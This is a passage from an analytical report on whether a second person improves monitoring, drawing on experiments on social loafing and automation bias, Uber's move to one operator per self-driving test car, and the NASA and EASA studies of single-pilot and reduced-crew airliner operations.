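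These partners did not reduce their effort when working together. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs together found 71 percent. By Cymek's formula, two independent people at the solo rate would have found 64 percent. The pairs did better because each member found slightly more than the people working alone, although the difference was not significant. The two members' misses were almost unrelated, with a correlation r of about 0.07 when the formula uses the members' own detection rates.

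The correlation between two people looking at the same thing probably doesn't get much lower than that. The partners in Cymek's experiment worked separately, never spoke and couldn't see each other's results, whereas two people in a car share a windshield and a schedule and talk to each other. Anything either partner saw could also count toward the pair's result, as if every call-out in a car worked.

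The solo detection rate explains much of the difference between these experiments. If sharing the task makes each person find 25 percent fewer problems, as in the 2018 experiments, and the partners' misses are independent, two people find more than one as long as a lone person would find less than about 89 percent. Above that, a lone person misses so few problems that a partner's catches can't make up for the loafing. Cymek's image searchers found only 40 percent alone, so pairs would have found more even with that much loafing. Cymek similarly concludes that a second person helps most when individuals fall far short of the desired level.

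In a test car the 89 percent threshold would be lower, because some call-outs come too late. If only half came in time and both members of a pair loafed by 25 percent, the pair would do better than a lone operator only if the lone operator caught fewer than 44 percent of hazards. An attentive operator surely catches more than that. An operator who looks down a third of the time, as the one in Tempe did, catches fewer hazards than an attentive one, so a partner adds more. The second person's value depends on how attentive the driver is that day, which a company can't know when it schedules the shift. A driver who knows that only they can brake may also loaf less than the students did, which would favor the pair.

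In Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were actually scripted to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and then to stop. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, so following a reliable partner didn't make them significantly worse. But they were no more alert than people working alone, even though their partner's marks had stopped. First inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, spent longer on each image than second inspectors did.

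Cymek and Manzey had obtained a worse result in 2022, when people did a quality-control task alongside two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's judgments cut their own checking substantially, though the pairs still found more defects than people working alone. Cymek suspects that the parallel tasks explain the worse result, since busy people have more reason to save effort. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with monitoring for attention. These results support taking tagging away from the driver, but they also suggest that the person who takes it over will become the more complacent of the two.

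The reliable partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, according to the British Psychological Society. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) reports that students with a robot teammate found an average of 3.3 of the five defects used for the comparison, while students working alone found 4.2. A test operator already has a machine teammate, the ADS, so adding a second person to the car may give the driver two partners to rely on.

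Pairs also raise more false alarms. In the 2024 experiment in which partners saw none of each other's marks, pairs wrongly marked an average of 3.0 spots across the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. A false call-out in a test car does little harm if the driver glances up and carries on. If there are twenty in a shift, the driver may start to ignore the partner, which lowers q, or may brake hard for nothing in front of another car.

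Results for trained professionals are also mixed. Cymek summarizes studies of mammograms read by two radiologists instead of one. Some found that two radiologists detected slightly more cancers, another found no gain, and in another the false alarms outweighed the gain. None measured how hard each radiologist looked, so loafing is only one possible explanation.

### Talking to the driver

The experiments on loafing mostly kept partners from talking, so they can't show whether conversation keeps a monitor alert. Research on passengers provides some indirect evidence. *Drivers Distracted More by Cell Phones Than by Passengers* (2008), a University of Utah press release, describes a driving-simulator experiment by the psychologists Frank Drews, Monisha Pasupathi and David Strayer. Drivers who talked on a cell phone were more likely to drift out of their lane and miss their exit than drivers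 who talked to a passenger.

The usual explanation for why passengers distract drivers less than callers do is that passengers can see the road. A passenger who notices heavy traffic may stop talking or mention it, while a caller keeps going. A second operator has the same view as the driver and could do this deliberately. But the experiment compares passenger conversations with phone calls, and talking with a passenger may still distract the driver, even if less than a call does.

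Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008), in *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, found the opposite the same year. Their simulated drivers did worst with an ordinary passenger, and about equally well with no passenger and with a "blind" passenger, who stood in for a caller. Rivardo and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the conversation topic, vacations, and participants' casual attitude may have affected the results. However, two operators who drive the same test loop many times might have similar conversations.

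Participants in both experiments were steering the car themselves. Talking takes attention away from steering, but it may help somebody who is only supervising an ADS. The studies therefore don't settle the former Uber operators' claim that a partner kept them awake. They do suggest that conversation about the road is safer than conversation about anything else.

### From students to test operators

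None of these experiments compared self-driving test cars with one operator to those with two, and neither Uber nor the NTSB published such a comparison. Cymek describes the experimental literature as very small even on the simpler question of whether two people monitor better than one.

The use of students matters less than it might seem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which seems too strong because Skitka and Mosier's training reduced commission errors. Test operators have a better reason to stay alert than students do, since a lapse in the car can kill someone. But they also see their software succeed for hundreds of hours, far longer than the students in Berlin, who saw theirs succeed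 for less than an hour.

Laboratory experiments probably understate loafing in one respect, because participants know researchers are watching them. Cymek makes this point in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* and expects a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Uber's night shifts in Tempe, where managers rarely looked at the video, fit that description closely.

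Other differences favor the real crew. The Berlin partners could not see each other or speak, so neither could notice that the other had stopped checking, as two people in the front seats can. According to Cymek, Domeinski and colleagues also found that people can work harder to make up for a partner who is performing badly. A driver who sees the partner nodding off may watch the road more carefully, although a partner who can't reach the brake has fewer ways to make up for an inattentive driver.

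The experimental tasks also differ from test driving. In the simulated chemical plant, participants had to stop other work and click on hidden readings to check the automation, so every check took effort. A test operator checks the software largely by looking through the windshield, where a driver tends to look anyway, so loafing should be less severe for the driver than for the partner with the laptop. The students also had more time to respond to a warning, since gauges in Skitka and Mosier's simulation stayed in the red for ten seconds, longer than the Tempe car's sensors had tracked Herzberg.

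Based on these experiments, a developer shouldn't assume that a second operator will halve the misses, and has good reason to expect the benefit to shrink over a shift. The laboratory percentages are of little use for predicting crashes.

### Reducing loafing

Individual feedback has the best evidence behind it. In the Berlin experiments, paired monitors who expected to learn their own results monitored about as carefully as people working alone. Uber's attention camera covered only the driver. A second camera aimed at the passenger seat would have let supervisors tell both operators how often each had looked away.

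Formal accountability may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This was a post hoc analysis, however, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites more favorable evidence from flight simulations, in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. The Berlin feedback may have worked better than an instruction because people expected somebody to show them a number.

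Separate duties should also help, because people loaf more when they merely duplicate someone else's work. But some ways of dividing the work can make a crew worse than a lone operator. Suppose the driver watches only the left side of the road and the partner only the right. With the hypothetical figures used earlier, the driver misses 20 percent of hazards on the left. The partner notices 80 percent of hazards on the right, but only half of the call-outs work, so the crew fails to handle 60 percent of the hazards on that side. Across both sides, the crew fails 40 percent of the time, twice as often as a lone operator.

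It is safer for the driver to watch the whole road and for the partner to do work that nobody else in the car is doing, such as watching the driver's eyes and checking what the software has detected. Any hazards the partner spots are then a bonus. Nobody else does the tagging either, but it takes the partner's eyes off the driver and the road.

Developers could adapt another method from airport security. Cymek describes how X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons into images of luggage, so that screeners see threats more often than real ones would appear. A developer can't project fake pedestrians onto a windshield, so it could instead give each operator a thumb button to press on noticing a hazard, and have engineers list all the hazards from the video afterward. If each operator pressed for 80 hazards out of 100 and neither pressed for 12, their misses would have a correlation of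 0.5. The company would then have measured the miss rate and the correlation, two of the inputs that are hypothetical in this report, and each operator would know that somebody was counting the hazards they personally noticed.

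## Proposals to fly airliners with one pilot

Uber told investigators that a tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. Aircraft makers have made a more ambitious version of this argument, that better cockpits could let one pilot do work that now takes two, but unlike Uber they have to convince a regulator first.

### Two ways to use fewer pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots in every jet airliner and in any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and allows a single pilot only in certain turboprops. According to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an overview in the Bosnian edition of Forbes, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether airliners could fly with one pilot.

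EASA distinguishes two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, and both work together during the other phases of flight. In single-pilot operations, which might follow, one pilot flies from departure to arrival with help from automation and staff on the ground. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

Solo cruise, in which one pilot flies the cruise phase alone, would extend an existing practice. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, then take 20 minutes to wake up properly. Solo cruise would last two to two and a half hours, and the resting pilot would leave the cockpit.

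### The case for fewer pilots

Airliner cockpit crews have shrunk over time. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a paper from the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute, counts four people in the cockpit of the de Havilland Comet in 1952, three in a Boeing 747-300 in 1983 and two in an Airbus A350 in 2015. It gives cost as the original reason for moving to one pilot, because airlines struggle to make money, and adds that a possible pilot shortage later became a major reason too.

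Forbes BiH adds that very little happens in the cockpit during cruise and that airlines would save on salaries and training. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues describe how automation and ground operators might support a single pilot. They expect that this arrangement, if implemented properly, could cut airlines' costs without reducing safety.

Supporters also make a safety argument. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, cites research finding that flight crews' actions contributed to more than 60 percent of fatal accidents in large transport aircraft. But as they point out, hardly anyone has data on how many accidents pilots prevent, so the figure reflects only the accidents pilots contribute to.

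Past cuts in crew size are also a weaker precedent than they look. When airlines dropped the radio operator and the flight engineer, equipment took over their tasks, and two pilots remained to check each other. Going from two pilots to one removes that checking as well as the second pilot's labor. In Uber's case, the unnamed source who called one operator a natural step between two and none overlooked this loss of checking.

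The savings from solo cruise are uncertain too. On very long flights, airlines now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and solo cruise could let two people cover some of those flights. But in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, the main report of a study for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no savings unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours, and found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Airlines would also have to pay for new systems and training.

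Forbes BiH, citing Reuters, reported that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. Lufthansa had also run trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

### The unions' case

Pilots' unions object to both proposals. IFALPA's *The Dangers of Reduced Crew Operations*, a summary from the international federation of pilots' associations, lists a heavier workload for the remaining pilot, the loss of monitoring and cross-checking, and the variety of emergencies a flight can face. Forbes BiH quotes Tony Lucas, a Qantas captain and union leader, as saying that when things go wrong, they go wrong fairly quickly.

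In the Air Line Pilots Association's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), the US union's president credits the safest period in American aviation partly to having at least two trained and rested pilots on board. That record doesn't isolate the second pilot's contribution, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Pilots' unions are also defending their members' jobs, although pilots' own safety is at stake too.

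ALPA also points to real emergencies, such as the 2009 US Airways flight that lost both engines to birds and landed in the Hudson River. This is a better argument against single-pilot flights than against solo cruise, because the birds struck shortly after takeoff, when the cruise proposal would still have both pilots at the controls.

### NASA's simulator experiment

NASA began studying single-pilot airliners in 2012, according to Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*. In 2017, Randall Bailey and colleagues, who worked with the FAA, published NASA's most direct comparison of flying with one pilot and with two. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes how 36 airline pilots in that study flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, in 18 crews of a captain and a first officer from the same airline.

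The pilots flew in three arrangements. In the first, both worked throughout. In the second, which NASA calls reduced crew operations, one rested in his seat, wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight, until the other called him back. In the third, one pilot flew alone. The cockpit had no new technology to help a lone pilot.

Each crew faced six failures over two days: unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft, the loss of both generators, and a rudder trim fault that made the aircraft physically hard to control. Some failures triggered no alert at first, and some disabled the autopilot.

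Every flight landed safely, but during failures lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than pilots in the other arrangements. When the workload became too high, pilots dropped tasks and made mistakes. Two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately and held their flight path better. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements and made more errors alone than in the reduced crews, although the researchers had not finished analyzing the errors when they published.

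Pilots rated normal flights as safe with two pilots, even if one was resting, but as unacceptable with one pilot alone. Once something failed, they generally found it unacceptable to have one pilot resting or only one pilot. Their opinions could reflect worries about jobs, but such worries don't explain the differences in checklist use as easily.

Kramer and colleagues describe the drive shaft failure, which cut power to some systems and set off a confusing series of lights. The most important response was to run the checklist that disconnected the damaged drive. Six crews or lone pilots flew in each arrangement.

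| | Two pilots | One pilot, with the other resting at first | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average safety rating by the pilot flying (1 is best, 7 worst) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

These groups are too small to support strong conclusions on their own. If two pilots were no better than one at choosing the right checklist, chance alone would give them a lead at least as large as 3 to 1 about 27 percent of the time. Lone pilots rated their workload at 67 out of 100, compared with averages of 42 and 47 for pilots in the other arrangements, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The difference in safety ratings was barely significant.

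Two of the six full crews never ran the right checklist, so a second pilot did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. But one lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the failure that he ran no checklist. None of the three lone pilots who lost cabin pressure put on an oxygen mask.

The experiment probably made solo cruise look better than it would be. The resting pilot had not been asleep, and he returned exactly two minutes after the alert. In five of the six reduced crews, the pilot flying waited for him before starting a checklist. If he had been asleep elsewhere in the aircraft, the pilot flying would have had to wait much longer or start alone.

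The experiment may also have made single-pilot flight look worse because it used today's cockpits, and nobody proposes to remove a pilot and leave the cockpit unchanged. ALPA cites the experiment as showing that single-pilot flying poses an unacceptable risk in an emergency. That is a fair account of the result for today's cockpits, and the researchers concluded that smaller crews would need a significant redesign of the automation. They also thought that neither proposal could go ahead without a reliable way to detect that the pilot flying was impaired.

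### EASA's study of solo cruise

EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with the German Aerospace Center among its partners. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten and colleagues then went through the events a crew might face, from a wrong heading to a fire, and asked whether one pilot could handle each as safely as two.

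If a pilot collapses or falls asleep, somebody needs to notice. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. They could see odd control inputs, sweating or closing eyes, and could ask a question. No available device could detect all of these problems, and Rutten and colleagues doubted that eye cameras would work reliably in all lighting or through sunglasses.

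Cabin crew could check on the pilot instead. If they came every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit, five times as long as a colleague took to notice. They might also miss a pilot who was confused but still upright, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden collapse at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, but give no unit. If that is per flight hour, the risk during a two-and-a-half-hour solo segment is one in 400,000. An airline with 100 long-haul flights a day, each with two such segments, would expect one collapse about every five and a half years.

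Fatigue is far more common. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots were also bored throughout. Waymo's operator in Mountain View seems to have dozed off after an hour, and an airline pilot alone in cruise would have less to look at, and for a longer time.

People are groggy after waking, a state called sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The makers' procedure would keep the resting pilot out of decisions until the grogginess had passed. But pilots in the simulator found a fixed waiting period unrealistic in an emergency, especially when the resting pilot was the captain.

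The A320 experiment found no harm from sleep inertia when crews dealt with an engine fire. That is reassuring, but few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because at 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act, and the resting pilot would have to wake up first.

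**Workload and cross-checking.** Pilots rated the workload of flying alone in normal cruise as comfortable. A complex failure could raise it much higher, though the effect varied a lot between crews. In a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

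That is a single mistake, but it shows that a second person can help in ways that don't depend on fast reactions. Berman saw from the jump seat that airline crews let many small errors pass, but two pilots normally discuss where to land.

Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks, but a solo segment, when one pilot flies while the other rests, can last two and a half. With two pilots awake, one can leave for a few minutes. A lone pilot would have to wait or wake the other.

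The researchers identified equipment and procedures that might replace parts of the second pilot's job:

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Remaining problem in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or asleep | Cameras, a device that the pilot must respond to regularly, visits by cabin crew | Less accurate or slower than a colleague |
| Takes over the aircraft | Autopilot keeps it stable until the resting pilot returns | The returning pilot may be groggy |
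| Checks decisions and inputs | Software checks predictable tasks | Software can't check every decision |
| Shares the work during a failure | Screens prompt each step and software calculates the effect on performance | Nobody had shown that it makes up for the missing pilot |

According to EASA's summary, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpits and "within the limits of the research", that solo cruise was as safe as flying with two pilots. This is not a finding that solo cruise is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The manufacturers may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but they can't expect a regulator to give them credit for equipment it hasn't seen.

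The study covered flying a whole trip with one pilot in less detail. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) made only a first attempt to identify the risks. If the pilot collapsed on such a flight, there would be no resting colleague to wake, so the equipment would have to land the aircraft or let somebody on the ground do it.

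### Decisions since then

In January 2025, before it published the study, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study came out in June, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend going further. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, took this to mean that the idea had stalled for the time being.

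EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology with two pilots on board. It describes a future "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and detect incapacity. If data from ordinary two-pilot flights showed a safety benefit, the agency might consider smaller crews in the longer term. Work on such equipment continues. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

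Manufacturers haven't given up either. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research, but gave little detail. The 2025 target for Project Connect has passed, and European rules still require two pilots.

The FAA has recently become stricter about flying smaller jets with one pilot. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), it announced on September 28, 2026, that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Citation business jets certified for two. Pilots could qualify for an exemption through special training and checks, but the FAA found incomplete records, training on the wrong kind of device and falsified records of checks.

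The FAA also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of other single-pilot Citations. Since both groups flew with one pilot, the comparison doesn't show how much a second would have helped. The falsified records are more relevant to test cars, because Pennsylvania's rule also let companies offer extra training in place of a second person. Such a rule protects people only if somebody checks that the training took place.

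### Who has to prove what

Airlines, business jets and test cars have all had rules, or no rules, about who must justify a smaller crew.

| | Normal crew | What a company or pilot had to show to use one person | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European airliner, 2026 | Two pilots | Safety at least equal to that of two pilots, before the rule could change | EASA |
| Citation jets under FAA exemption, until 2026 | Two pilots | Special training and checks | Exemption holders and examiners, under FAA oversight |
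| Pennsylvania test car on roads above 25 mph, from July 2018 | Two people | A plan for extra driver training | PennDOT |
| Uber test car in Arizona, autumn 2017 | No state rule on crew size | Nothing | Uber itself |

When Uber cut its crews from two people to one in autumn 2017, Arizona did not require a permit to test, and Pennsylvania had not yet written its guidance. As far as the record shows, Uber did not have to demonstrate anything to anyone outside the company. The only test Uber described concerned note-taking, and the department that wanted more cars on the road was responsible for weighing the risk.

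A standard of equal safety has drawbacks. Nobody has measured exactly how many accidents the second pilot prevents, so a company can't easily prove its equipment prevents as many, and a regulator could block a safe change for years as a result. It is also reasonable to hold an aircraft with 300 people on board to a stricter standard than a car with two.

But when nobody requires proof, the same uncertainty can let a company remove the second person. EASA's method of trying the equipment with the full crew still on board would have suited Uber. It could have given the driver the tablet and kept the second operator until it had compared working with one operator and with two. Instead, it removed the second operator first, and Robbie Miller, the manager who wanted co-drivers back in the cars, had to argue for reversing the change.
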